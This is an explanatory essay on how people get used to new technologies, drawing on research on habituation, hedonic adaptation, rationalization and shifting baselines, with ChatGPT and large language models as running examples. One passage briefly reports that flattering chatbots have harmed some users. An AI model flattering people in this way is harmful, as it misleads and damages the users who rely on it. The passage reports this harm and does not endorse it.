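# How quickly new technologies come to seem ordinary, and what follows

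## What does it mean for a technology to become normal?

On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions in conversational prose. It runs on a large language model, software that has extracted patterns from billions of pieces of human-made data and writes by picking one probable word after another. Its answers can therefore sound logical and still be wrong, as the researchers told participants in *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025).

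OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT as a free research preview and warned that it sometimes wrote plausible nonsense. The next day, someone created a Reddit forum for it, r/ChatGPT. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the forum's first three years. They concluded that its users had at first seen ChatGPT as an exceptional new technology but had come to see it as an everyday consumer product.

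Normalization is the process by which people come to treat something new as ordinary. When people say that a technology has become normal, they can mean at least four things: that everyone uses it, that nobody remarks on it any more, that the pleasure or distress it first brought has faded (psychologists call this hedonic adaptation), or that people approve of it or at least find it acceptable. We can call these four senses use, attention, feeling and approval.

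A technology can be normal in some respects and not in others. A woman who has driven to work for twenty years uses her car daily and would never think to mention it. In those two respects, cars are as normal as anything in her life. But she still feels sick when she passes a wreck on the motorway, and she may enjoy an empty road on a summer evening as much as she did at nineteen. She may also think her city would be better with half the traffic, even though she keeps driving. Her neighbour, who never learned to drive, may have no objection to cars at all.

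Researchers have already documented people using large language models without approving of them. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students at a large American university between May and September 2025. All but one used the models. Thirty-five reported hallucinations, meaning answers that the model had made up; 28 named overreliance as a risk, and 25 described losing trust in the tool. One student compared being known as a ChatGPT user to wearing a scarlet letter. Fifteen justified their own use partly by saying that their peers did the same. In the interviewers' account, a failure makes the user notice a risk, the user works around it and finds a reason to tolerate what remains, and the next failure restarts the cycle. So these students, too, were still paying attention to the technology. The interviewers chose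 them from respondents to a survey on AI use at one university, so the proportions are weak evidence about users in general, but the interviews are good evidence that a person can depend on a tool daily and think badly of it.

### One word for the common and the good

Someone who calls ChatGPT normal, then, could mean any of four things. Experimental evidence also suggests that people ordinarily combine two of these meanings when they think about what is normal. Bear and Knobe, in *Normality* (2016), asked 92 people about 20 everyday quantities, such as hours of television in a day. One group guessed the average amount of each, another gave the ideal amount, and a third said what amount was normal.

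For television, the mean answers were 4.00 hours for the average amount, 2.34 for the ideal and 3.03 for the normal. For checking a phone, they were about 45 times a day for the average, 13 for the ideal and 37 for the normal. Separate groups gave the three answers, so nobody was deliberately choosing a number between the other two. People's views of how much television one ought to watch apparently affect their views of how much is normal.

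The pattern has exceptions. In 14 of the 20 cases, the normal amount lay between the average and the ideal, but in six it did not. For example, people thought it normal for a doctor to run about 18.5 minutes late, slightly worse than their estimate of the average and far from their ideal of four. When Bear and Knobe repeated the study with a colleague and a larger sample, three of the six exceptions remained. They infer that some other factor is involved, but they have not identified it.

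Those correlations come from familiar topics, on which people already have opinions. To test for cause, Bear and Knobe invented a hunting tool, the "stagnar", that nobody could have opinions about. They showed 302 people a hundred stagnars of different lengths for one second each. Every stagnar had a letter grade for how well it worked in hunting. Bear and Knobe independently varied whether most stagnars were short or long and which length got the best grades. Afterwards, some participants moved a slider to produce a normal stagnar, and others to produce an average one.

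Both the average length and the best length influenced the length people gave as normal. Good stagnars had not simply distorted people's memory of the typical one, since the best length pulled answers slightly the other way among participants asked to produce an average stagnar. The effect was modest. Together, the two factors accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in the answers, and 47 percent of the normal stagnars fell between average and ideal, compared with the third expected by chance.

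If people use what is good to judge what is normal, they may also use what is normal to judge what is good. This second inference matters more for new technologies, because it would let a technology gain approval simply by spreading. Bear and Knobe raise this possibility but call the evidence limited. Most of it comes from children. In one study they cite, children who heard that a certain group always eats orange berries inferred that it would be wrong for a member to eat another kind.

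In their newspaper essay *Caught in the normalisation trap*, Bear and Knobe went further than their data. They wrote that people can separate the typical from the acceptable, but that doing so takes discipline and is the exception. Knobe (2022), in *The Average Isn't Normal*, similarly holds that in everyday thinking people tend to rely on a value-laden idea of the normal rather than the statistical average. The graduate students complicate this. Fifteen of them cited common use as a reason to carry on, yet many remained uneasy about the tool. Common use seems to have given them an excuse, which is weaker than approval.

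### How a household tames a device

Experiments of this kind record a judgment at one moment. Domestication theory, which comes from the study of media and technology, describes how people absorb a strange new device into everyday routines over months and years. Haddon (2007), in *Roger Silverstone's legacies*, traces the theory to British research on television and home computers around 1990, particularly to his late collaborator Roger Silverstone. The metaphor comes from the taming of wild animals.

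Silverstone and his collaborators distinguished four processes:

- **Appropriation** is how a household manages the device's arrival.
- **Objectification** is finding it a place, both in a room and in the meaning the family attaches to its things.
- **Incorporation** is fitting it into routines and into the timetable of the day.
- **Conversion** is displaying it to outsiders and so telling them something about oneself.

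The evidence is mostly qualitative. The first project produced 20 case studies of nuclear families, and later projects studied teleworkers, single parents and people near retirement. The researchers examined how household members bargained and quarrelled over the rules for using devices, and which devices they rejected.

Familiarity is partly a product of design, so it can begin before people take a technology home. *Design and the domestication of information and communication technologies* (Silverstone and Haddon, 1996) retells the design historian Adrian Forty's history of the radio set. A 1924 receiver had exposed wires and valves. Once radio became a mass-market product, manufacturers housed the components in wooden cabinets that matched living-room furniture, and later in futuristic cases of bakelite, an early plastic.

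ChatGPT may be a loosely similar case. It came from a series of models that, according to OpenAI, finished training in early 2022. By November the company had trained it further on dialogue and released it in a free chat window, so people encountered a new kind of software in the familiar form of a conversation.

Silverstone and Haddon describe domestication as making technologies, or failing to make them, "acceptable and familiar". Their own material shows that neither acceptance nor familiarity is guaranteed. They spoke to four early buyers of the CD-i, a multimedia player from the Dutch company Philips, and two of them had passed the machine on or abandoned it within six months. Peil and Röser describe domestication as an open cycle with no fixed end. They note that early Norwegian studies added the terms re-domestication, for when people later give a device a new role, and de-domestication,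 for when they give it up. Some of the Norwegian researchers also applied the idea outside the home, studying how a whole society domesticated the car.

Researchers disagree about how well this concept fits large language models. Viana and colleagues argue that the televisions and early computers in the original studies stayed the same once they were in the house, whereas language models keep changing and give inconsistent answers, so users can never quite finish taming them. But Dai and colleagues found the concept useful for ChatGPT. They reasoned that people post about what they still find noteworthy. Over three years, basic use, applications such as programming, and speculation about what the technology would do next each took up a smaller share of the forum they studied.

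The two findings are compatible because they concern different senses of normal. The forum posts mostly track attention, while the interviews track approval and the work of continuing to use a technology. Neither group represents the general public, since Reddit's users skew young, male, white and educated.

### AI as "normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, use "normal" in another sense. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which they consider normal even though both changed the world. They contrast this with the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They offer the claim as a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and a recommendation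 that people treat it as a tool they can and should control.

The argument depends on separating three steps. Researchers invent methods, such as the large language model. Companies turn methods into products. People and organizations then adopt the products and rearrange their work around them. The steps happen at different speeds, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic and social effects to take decades because those effects depend on the last step.

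In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate the core of their thesis, that a long chain of causes lies between a more capable AI system and any effect on society. They argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy a system, which gives individuals, institutions and governments many points at which to intervene, so the speed of development matters less than it seems. They think this would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves, since many of the limits on a system's power lie outside it. This last claim is the most open to dispute, because anyone who expects a sudden jump in capability, or systems that can do harm before anyone deploys them, will think that several of those points of intervention could disappear.

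The thesis that AI is a normal technology is about how AI spreads and who controls it, not how people feel about it. Someone could accept the thesis and still be astonished by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that normal does not mean mundane or predictable, and they suspect that their title misled some readers. They point out that nobody could have predicted the social effects of cars and social media from the technology alone. They add that most observers were surprised by AI companions and by the harm that flattering chatbots have done to some users, while the election manipulation that many had predicted did not materialize.

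If the main effects of AI take decades, people will be used to the technology long before most of its consequences arrive.

### Shock and hidden danger

Whether that is fortunate depends on what getting used to a technology does to people's judgment. Iterative deployment, the practice of releasing AI systems in steps so that society can adjust to each, reflects the hopeful view that each small surprise makes the next one easier to absorb. In 2022 OpenAI called ChatGPT the latest step in its iterative deployment, but the benefits it listed were mostly lessons for the company. Earlier releases had informed its safety measures, and public feedback would reveal problems it did not yet know about.

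Fast normalization may protect people from shock, but it may also hide danger from them, and r/ChatGPT gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. Dai and colleagues found that while posts about everyday uses were declining, posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and about emotional attachment to it began to rise almost immediately after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Their monitoring method, run on the old posts, detects the change as early as October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged it. The study does not show that familiarity caused the delay, since the company and the public might have been as slow with a product that still amazed them. But the change was publicly visible, and it happened in a product that users had already begun to treat as ordinary.

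## Why does a striking thing stop striking us?

Someone who moves into a flat beside a railway hears every train in the first week. By the second month she sleeps through the freight trains at night. Her hearing hasn't changed and the trains are as loud as before, but she no longer responds to them. Psychologists call this habituation, the weakening of a response to a stimulus that repeats without consequence. It is the simplest explanation of why people stop remarking on a new technology. Habituation affects only attention, so she may still dislike the trains as much as ever.

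Researchers have described habituation since 1887. *Habituation to pain* defines it as the weakening of a response with repetition, for reasons other than tired senses or muscles. The usual list of its features, which appears in *Learning in Plants*, starts with a decline that is steep at first and then flattens. The response returns if the stimulus stops for long enough, so someone who no longer notices passing freight trains will probably hear them again after a month abroad. A strong new stimulus can also restore the response. According to the same list, habituation is faster when stimuli are weak or rapidly repeated, and it carries over to similar stimuli. Small, frequent and similar novelties should therefore be among the easiest to stop noticing.

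Habituation is common across the animal kingdom. According to *Analysis of Habituation Learning in Mealworm Pupae (Tenebrio molitor)*, one suggested function is to save animals the time and energy they would otherwise spend on useless responses. Habituation becomes dangerous when a signal is almost always harmless but occasionally serious.

### Warnings that people stop heeding

Computer security warnings are signals of that kind. According to Vance, Jenkins and colleagues in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, people stop paying attention to a warning because they form a mental model of it when they first see it. The brain unconsciously compares each later warning with this model and suppresses its response when the two match. A warning that looks different each time should therefore keep attention longer. Vance and colleagues tested such warnings, which they call polymorphic, in two experiments.

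The first measured attention directly. Fifteen people lay in a brain scanner at the same hour on five consecutive days while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day they saw 20 warnings four times each in a fixed form, and another 20 in four variants: with a symbol, on a red background, with a jiggle, or zooming into view. The average number of points on which their eyes rested fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Activity in the visual areas of the brain fell within each session. Attention recovered only partly overnight, and it fell more slowly for the varied warnings. Most of the decline may come very early. An earlier scanning study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found a dramatic drop in visual processing at only the second exposure to a warning.

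A person can glance at a warning and still obey it, so Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 102 students over three working weeks. They built an app store and asked the students to install and rank three apps a day on their own phones. Before each installation, a notice listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers forbade any app that could charge the user's credit card, delete photos, record sound at any time or sell browsing data. The students passed a quiz on these rules and knew they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

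At first, both groups of students turned down 87 percent of the risky apps. After three weeks, even though they saw fewer than five warnings a day, the 55 students who always saw the same warning turned down only 55 percent. The 47 students whose warning kept changing turned down 76 percent, so variation prevented about two thirds of the decline. A day or more away from the warnings roughly doubled the odds that a student would refuse the next risky app, though this estimate is imprecise. Varying the warning made no measurable difference to this recovery.

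The students apparently still disapproved of the risky permissions they had been letting through. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the four risky ones at 6.03 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 1.97 for the safe permissions.

Habituation is not the only possible cause. No student was harmed by a risky app, so some may have learned that the notice was a false alarm, which Vance and colleagues call the "crying wolf" effect. This cannot easily explain the gap between the groups, because the changing notice was just as false and students kept heeding it more often. It could explain part of the decline that both groups shared, as could impatience, since a student who refused an app had to find another. The task was also assigned and the permissions were invented, so the exact percentages would probably not carry over to people using their phones as they please.

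If the result broadly carries over, people should quickly stop noticing a device that stays the same, while one that keeps changing should hold their attention for longer, provided they can see the changes.

### Lottery winners and accident victims

Feelings fade too, through a process called hedonic adaptation, which can take years when the change in a person's circumstances is lasting. The best-known evidence for it is a small study, *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978), which interviewed 22 people who had won between $50,000 and $1 million in the Illinois state lottery, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and 22 controls from the same areas as the winners. Everyone rated their happiness from 0 to 5, along with the pleasure they took in ordinary things such as talking with a friend or eating breakfast.

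| Average rating (0 to 5) | Lottery winners | Controls | Accident victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness now | 4.00 | 3.82 | 2.96 |
| Happiness in the past | 3.77 | 3.32 | 4.41 |
| Happiness expected in the future | 4.20 | 4.14 | 4.32 |
| Pleasure in everyday things | 3.33 | 3.82 | 3.48 |

The lottery winners were not reliably happier than the controls, and they took less pleasure in everyday things. Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman proposed two mechanisms, contrast and habituation. Contrast makes an everyday pleasure such as breakfast seem small next to winning the lottery. Habituation weakens the pleasures that money buys as the winner gets used to them. The researchers expected both mechanisms to work in the opposite direction for the accident victims and soften the loss.

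The victims rated their present happiness above the midpoint of the scale but almost a full point below the controls, so the scores do not support the frequent retelling of the study as proof that winners and victims end up equally happy. The design is also weak for studying adaptation. Nobody had interviewed these people before the win or the accident, so their earlier happiness is known only from their memories, and the victims may well have remembered their old lives as better than they were. With 22 people in a group, a real but moderate gain from winning could easily have gone undetected.

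### What people do not get used to

Panel studies put the same questions to the same people every year, so researchers can compare a person's answers before and after losing a job or a spouse without relying on memory. *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004) used data on more than 24,000 people in Germany over 15 years. People who became unemployed reported much lower satisfaction with life and then moved back towards their old level. On average they did not fully recover, even after they had found new work.

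In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues examined twenty waves of German panel data and also found little adaptation to unemployment among men. They could not reject the hypothesis that people adapt completely to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child and layoff, but this does not show that they do so. Richard Lucas, one of Clark's co-authors, reviewed the field separately. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness*, he concluded that people return to their previous satisfaction within a couple of years of marrying and about seven years after losing a spouse. He also concluded that, on average, they do not return to it after divorce, unemployment or serious disability, so the evidence on divorce conflicts.

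Research on disability gives the clearest measure of how incomplete recovery can be. In *Does Happiness Adapt?*, Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) estimated that people who become disabled regain about 30 to 50 percent of the well-being they lost, depending on the severity of the disability. They caution that these figures should be treated as illustrative.

So the strong version of hedonic adaptation, in which everyone returns to a personal set point whatever happens, is probably false. People adapt to many things, but at different speeds, and to some things only in part. These studies measured overall life satisfaction and did not look at technology, but they do suggest a distinction between getting used to a technology and recovering from its effects. A person might stop being amazed by a translation program within months, while a translator who lost her living to it could still be worse off,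 and feel it, many years later.

### The arithmetic of a moving baseline

The simple arithmetic model below illustrates why the pace of change affects what people feel. Its numbers are invented, and it leaves out most of psychology.

Call the present level of something x. It could be the speed of travel or the ability of a computer program. Call the baseline r, the level against which a person judges the present one. What she feels in any period is the difference, x − r. Between one period and the next, her baseline moves a fraction a of the way towards the present level:

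new r = r + a(x − r)

If a is 0.5, she closes half the gap each period. If a is 0.1, she adapts slowly.

Now let x rise by a steady gain, g, in every period. Some of last period's feeling remains, namely the share 1 − a that adaptation has not yet removed, and the new gain comes on top of it:

new felt change = g + (1 − a) × old felt change

The felt change climbs at first and then levels off. To find where, set the old and new felt change equal and call both f. Then f = g + (1 − a)f, so f = g/a. At that point the baseline rises by a × g/a = g each period, as fast as the level x does. x can keep rising forever, and she will feel the same mild improvement each period.

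Suppose a = 0.5 and she gains 10 units, either in one leap or in ten steps of 1. In both cases she starts fully adapted, with a felt change of zero.

| Period | Felt change, one leap of 10 | Felt change, ten steps of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.875 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 1.998 |
| 11 | 0.01 | 0.999 |
| Sum over all periods | 20 | 20 |

She feels the leap as 10 at its peak. The steps never feel like more than 2, which is g/a, although by the tenth period she has gained as much. The felt changes add up to 20 in both cases, because her baseline has to rise 10 units and each period it rises by half the change she feels.

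The two histories have equal sums, but whether they are equivalent depends on how people act on their feelings. Suppose that she acts, say by writing to her representative, only when the felt change exceeds 3. The leap would move her to act in the first two periods, but the ten steps never would. If she adapts more slowly, with a = 0.1, the ten steps build up to a felt change of about 6.5, much nearer to the peak of the leap. So gradual change escapes notice in this model only if people adapt quickly relative to the pace of the gains.

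The panel studies contradict the model in at least one respect. The model's baseline always catches up with the present level, but people who lose their health or their work often seem to keep feeling part of the loss. To fit these people, the baseline would have to stop short of the present level. Clark and colleagues also found that events affected satisfaction before they took place, but a person in the model cannot anticipate anything. The model also does not cover shifting baselines, in which people forget the earlier state or never knew it.

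### Warming to what is already there

Habituation and adaptation both make people more indifferent. Kristin Laurin, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, has studied how people go further and come to think better of an unwelcome thing because it is now in place, which she calls rationalization. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) she reports three field studies of political changes that took effect on a known date.

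The first concerned San Francisco's ban on the sale of plastic water bottles in 2014. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, Laurin surveyed 29 residents just before the ban and 50 in the week after it. The later group thought the ban was less inconvenient and less of a threat to people's rights. The groups were small and made up of different people, so the result would be weak evidence on its own.

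For the second study she recruited 248 smokers in Ontario, which was about to ban smoking in public parks and on restaurant patios. All of them estimated how much of their smoking they did in those places. Shortly before the law took effect, 127 of them answered again and gave about the same figures. The other 121 answered again two days after it took effect and reported having smoked there less than they had first said. Laurin thinks they had adjusted their memories to make the law seem like less of a loss. Some may instead have been reluctant to report a habit that had just become illegal.

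The third study is the strongest, partly because Laurin registered her design and analysis in advance. She surveyed 621 Americans three times about their attitudes to Donald Trump: in early December 2016, shortly before his inauguration in January 2017, and in the three days after it. After the inauguration, nearly twice as many people had become more positive as had become more negative. The shift also appeared among people who had preferred another candidate, and among those who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony.

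Laurin thinks people's attitudes warmed because the new presidency had come to feel real. In the third study, the presidency did feel more real to people after the inauguration, and this seemed to account for their warmer attitudes, though that part of the evidence is a correlation. People also tend to overestimate how much a future event will distress them, so the presidency might simply have turned out better than they had feared. But three days gave them little time to find that out, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that the shift did not depend on whether people had recently learned anything that changed their opinion of Trump.

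An earlier pair of experiments helps to explain when people rationalize. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, told 76 students that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. Some also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and the law would definitely take effect. Others read that it would take effect if officials voted for it, which was likely. Compared with students who read only the experts' view, frequent drivers liked the lower limits more when the law was certain and less when it was only likely. Infrequent drivers, who had little at stake, showed neither effect.

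The second experiment repeated the test on 258 Americans, using a ban on phones while driving. People who believed a ban was certain attached less importance to using a phone at the wheel, while those who believed officials might still vote it down attached more, even when the chance was small. Neither effect appeared when the same text described a ban in India. This counts against the idea that people simply take a settled law as a sign that the law is good, because that inference would apply equally to India.

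Rationalization differs from boredom in three ways. Boredom needs repetition, while the shift in Laurin's studies came within days of a single event. A bored person can lose interest without changing her opinion, as the students with the app store did with the risky permissions, whereas a person who rationalizes changes her opinion and perhaps her memory too. People can also get bored with things that don't affect them, but in the 2012 experiments they rationalized only restrictions that would affect them and that they could not escape.

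The effect has limits. Laurin and colleagues suspect that some impositions would be too sudden or abhorrent for anyone to rationalize. Public opinion also doesn't always shift much after a decision is settled. According to the Association for Psychological Science, support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court's ruling in Roe v. Wade, but attitudes shifted less after the later ruling on same-sex marriage. In the Association's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, Laurin concludes that polls about a proposed policy will overestimate how much opposition remains once it is in force. By the same reasoning, a limit on some technology might be least popular while its passage is still in doubt.

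Unlike laws, technologies rarely become compulsory on a single day, and at first most people can decline them. If Laurin is right about what triggers rationalization, it should appear mainly where people feel they cannot avoid a technology, for example when an employer requires a tool or when they conclude that everybody else will use it anyway. Even then, people may not rationalize, since many of the graduate students Viana and colleagues interviewed kept using language models without coming to like them.

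## How does the standard of comparison move without our noticing?

The arithmetic model of a moving baseline did not specify where the baseline comes from. To judge whether a bay holds many fish, or whether a March is warm, a person has to compare it with something, usually what she remembers, what older people have told her, or what the last few years were like. Any of these can change while she believes she is applying the same standard.

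In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how people in his field tended to judge a fish stock against its size at the start of their own careers. By the time the next generation started work, the stock had shrunk, and the newcomers took the smaller size as their baseline. Pauly called this the shifting baseline syndrome.

Suppose a fish stock shrinks by a fifth during each scientist's career. After four successive careers, only 41 percent of the fish remain (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), but each scientist has seen a loss of only 20 percent. A scientist who sets out to restore the stock to its normal level may then aim for the level of her first year at work. Most modern stock assessments guard against this by including historical catches or by reconstructing how far the stock had already fallen when good data begin.

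In 2009, Papworth and colleagues divided shifting baseline syndrome into two forms. In generational amnesia, each generation takes the world it was born into as normal because older people's knowledge never reaches it. In personal amnesia, people forget how things were earlier in their own lives. An older neighbour can correct generational amnesia, but may have personal amnesia too.

### What old fishers remember

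The best-known evidence for generational amnesia comes from Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had declined steeply over about 60 years. Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues surveyed 108 fishers from three generations. The old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as the young ones did. On the best fishing day of their lives, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large reef fish, as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realized that large fish had ever been common, although people who had caught them were still alive.

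The comparison of best days overstates the decline a little. A man who has fished for fifty years has had more chances at a lucky day, so some gap would appear even if the sea had not changed, and old men may exaggerate. But neither problem is likely to account for most of a gap that size, and the numbers of depleted species and sites show the same pattern. Other surveys have found similar differences, including *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California*, in which older fishers tended to report a larger decline since 1970 than younger ones did.

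In Arraial do Cabo, a fishing town in Brazil, 73 percent of the older beach-seine fishers recognized that one species of shark was overexploited, while beginners believed it was naturally rare. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, which reports this finding, also describes how fishers there replaced the vanished species with others that earlier fishers had ignored or used only as bait. Beginners therefore have a full day's work and a catch to sell, and little reason to suspect that anything is missing.

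To establish the syndrome, researchers need an independent record of the fish or the birds as well as a difference between old and young, since otherwise the older people might simply be nostalgic. Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009), a press release about the research by Papworth and colleagues, ends with a warning that time can warp individual and collective memories and that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring.

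In *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020) wrote that there was little empirical evidence for the syndrome despite growing recognition of it, and then offered some from a survey of how the public perceives bird numbers. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), the baseline did appear to shift with each generation. A few people also showed personal amnesia, meaning that they had a good grasp of how common the birds were now but remembered no change. For the house sparrow and the tree pipit, older participants were more likely to know about the decline and to support conservation. The researchers did not find this pattern for the cuckoo, which is also declining.

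*Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2021) found little sign of such a shift among people who monitor and manage birds in England. Researchers asked 44 professionals and volunteers about the current, maximum and target numbers of six species, and the participants' experience had no significant effect on their answers. The sample was small, but the researchers calculated that any effect a larger one revealed would have been too small to matter much in practice. For one species, the answers about conservation priority hinted at a "lifting baseline", in which the standard of comparison rises as a species recovers.

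The surveys are compatible if the syndrome depends on what information people have about the past. Fishers in the Gulf of California had mostly their own catches to judge by, whereas people who manage birds in England can look up counts made before they were hired. This explanation is a guess, since none of these studies varied access to records.

### Two billion remarks about the weather

Generations take decades to replace each other. Moore, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, and her colleagues asked whether the standard of comparison also moves within a few years. Weather was a good test because thermometers record how it actually changes and people talk about it constantly.

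Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, collected every Twitter post that carried a location in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, a total of 2.18 billion posts from 12.8 million users. They used a word list to find posts about weather and checked the method by hand on 6,000 posts. They took the average temperature from 1981 to 1990 as a fixed reference for each county and week of the year.

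Since the 1980s, some counties had warmed more than others, and by different amounts in different seasons. The researchers used these differences to test whether people comment less on a given temperature where it has recently been common. They adjusted for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users, and lasting differences between counties.

People posted more about weather that was unusual for the place and the time of year, but this effect faded when the same unusual weather recurred year after year. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3 °C colder than the reference drew extra comment at first, but none in counties that had experienced the same anomaly for more than five years in a row. Comment on hot, humid weeks faded even faster, although that estimate is less precise and depends on leaving out dry places, where the effects were smaller and very uncertain.

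Moore and colleagues then worked out which past years had cancelled the surprise. They were the years between two and eight years earlier, and those between two and four years earlier counted most. So the baseline in year y is a weighted average of recent temperatures, T:

baseline(y) = w₂T(y − 2) + w₃T(y − 3) + … + w₈T(y − 8)

Suppose people judge each year's temperature against a baseline, which is a weighted average of past years. If the temperature rises by a steady amount, g, each year, then each year is warmer than its baseline by g × L, where L is the weighted average age of the years in the baseline. If the climate warms by 0.05 °C a year for 80 years and L is four years, the last year is 4 °C warmer than the first but only 0.2 °C warmer than people expect. Ordinary variation from one year to the next can easily hide a difference of 0.2 °C.

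The researchers ran a version of this calculation on 40 climate simulations of the 21st century under a high-emissions scenario. The warming was very large relative to 1981–2010 but stayed only slightly above zero relative to the moving baseline, and in 26 percent of years the weather was cooler than people would have expected.

The standard can move without anyone forgetting the past. A woman may remember the snow of her childhood well and still not be surprised by a bare February, because the last five were bare too. Her expectations, rather than her memories, seem to determine what she remarks on. In one respect this is more troubling than amnesia, because reminding her of the snow might not change what she notices.

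### Silence without relief

When people stop remarking on cold weeks, they may have adapted by buying warmer coats or insulating their houses, so that the cold no longer does them much harm. Or the cold may hurt them as much as before but no longer surprise them. Counting weather posts doesn't show which has happened.

Moore and colleagues separated them by looking at mood. They scored the posts that contained no weather words, using two standard tools that rate positive and negative language. Weeks that were extremely cold or extremely hot and humid made people's posts about everything else more negative. As far as the researchers could measure, this effect did not fade even after five to ten years of continuous exposure, long after people had stopped mentioning the weather.

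An official who tracked a heat problem by counting complaints would have wrongly concluded after about five years that it was over. Any record of what people talk about can mislead in the same way, including the forum posts in which Dai and colleagues saw ChatGPT become an everyday product.

The result has weaknesses. The researchers compared counties with different histories instead of following the same people for fifteen years, and people move in and out of counties. Words in a post are a crude measure of mood, and failing to find evidence of adaptation does not show that there was none. Media organizations, which have their own reasons to mention the weather, made up less than 5 percent of the sample, but news coverage may have influenced what other people posted about. The finding also covers only ordinary temperatures. Moore and colleagues suspect that people get used to storms, droughts,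 wildfires and floods less easily, because these are more conspicuous and do more damage.

The researchers also ran a simple first test of whether the moving baseline affects opinion. Belief in climate change was higher in counties where recent temperatures were high relative to that baseline, even after they allowed for total warming since the 1980s. They describe this as an initial result. If it holds up, people's beliefs depend partly on how fast things have changed lately, and less on how much they have changed in total.

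Moore and colleagues call their finding a "boiling frog" effect. *A Creepy World* (2014), an essay on slow change in nature and society, tells the usual story that a frog dropped into boiling water jumps out, but a frog in cold water that warms very slowly notices nothing and cooks to death. In fact, a healthy frog that is free to leave will try to get out once the water becomes too hot, and Moore and colleagues themselves call the metaphor apocryphal.

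Even as a metaphor, the frog story fits their data badly, because the frog feels nothing, whereas the Americans who stopped mentioning the cold apparently went on feeling it. The story does capture their argument that people may never act against a slow deterioration that they would have chosen to avoid had they seen it coming. *A Creepy World* uses the frog to make a different point, that a system under slow pressure can reach a threshold and then change abruptly. People who judge by a moving baseline would struggle to see this coming, since the baseline reflects only how fast things have changed recently, not how near the threshold is.

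### When the category itself moves

Fishers and Twitter users compared a quantity with what they expected. People also sort things into categories, such as blue or threatening, and a category can stretch or shrink depending on how often they see examples of it. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues tested this in seven studies, reported in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018).

In the basic version, 21 students at Harvard saw 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second each, in colours from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each dot was blue. For one group, half of the dots always came from the blue end of the range. For the other group, that share fell in steps from 50 percent to 6 percent after the first 200 dots. By the end, this group was calling dots in the middle of the range blue that it had earlier called not blue, though nobody started to see a very purple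 dot as blue.

The shift was hard to prevent. It occurred even when the researchers told students that blue dots would definitely become rarer, when they asked students to stay consistent, and when they offered ten dollars to the five most consistent, though the money seems to have made it smaller. The shift was about the same size whether the share of blue dots dropped all at once or in steps. With 37 students, that study could have missed a moderate difference, but the result is a reason to doubt that a standard moves only when change is too slow to see.

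Levari and colleagues found the same thing with more complicated judgments. When threatening faces became rare, students judged more of the ambiguous faces to be threats. When unethical research proposals became rare, participants acting as ethics reviewers rejected more of the ambiguous proposals. The researchers suggest this may be one reason people who work on a social problem fail to recognize their own success.

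The opposite case, in which examples become more common, is more relevant to a spreading technology. Levari and colleagues tested it by showing 22 students a series of dots in which the share from the blue end rose from 6 to 50 percent. The students became less likely to call a middling dot blue. If the same holds for warnings or accidents, people who see more of them will stop counting the borderline ones but still recognize the flagrant ones. But the evidence for this narrowing is one small experiment with colours, which the researchers did not repeat with faces or proposals.

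Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that many studies, mostly of visual search, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, because they become more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target. In Levari's own experiments, people became more willing to do so as targets became rarer. Until psychologists know which tasks produce which effect, nobody can predict with much confidence whether more mishaps would make people slower or quicker to call something a mishap.

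### Making a slow change visible

If gradual change goes unnoticed because each step looks like the last, showing the same change differently might help. Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 people about Townsville, a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating (*Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, the manuscript version of *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, 2025). Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The others saw a graph showing only whether the lake froze each year. The researchers matched the graphs in pairs so that the trend over time was equally strong in both.

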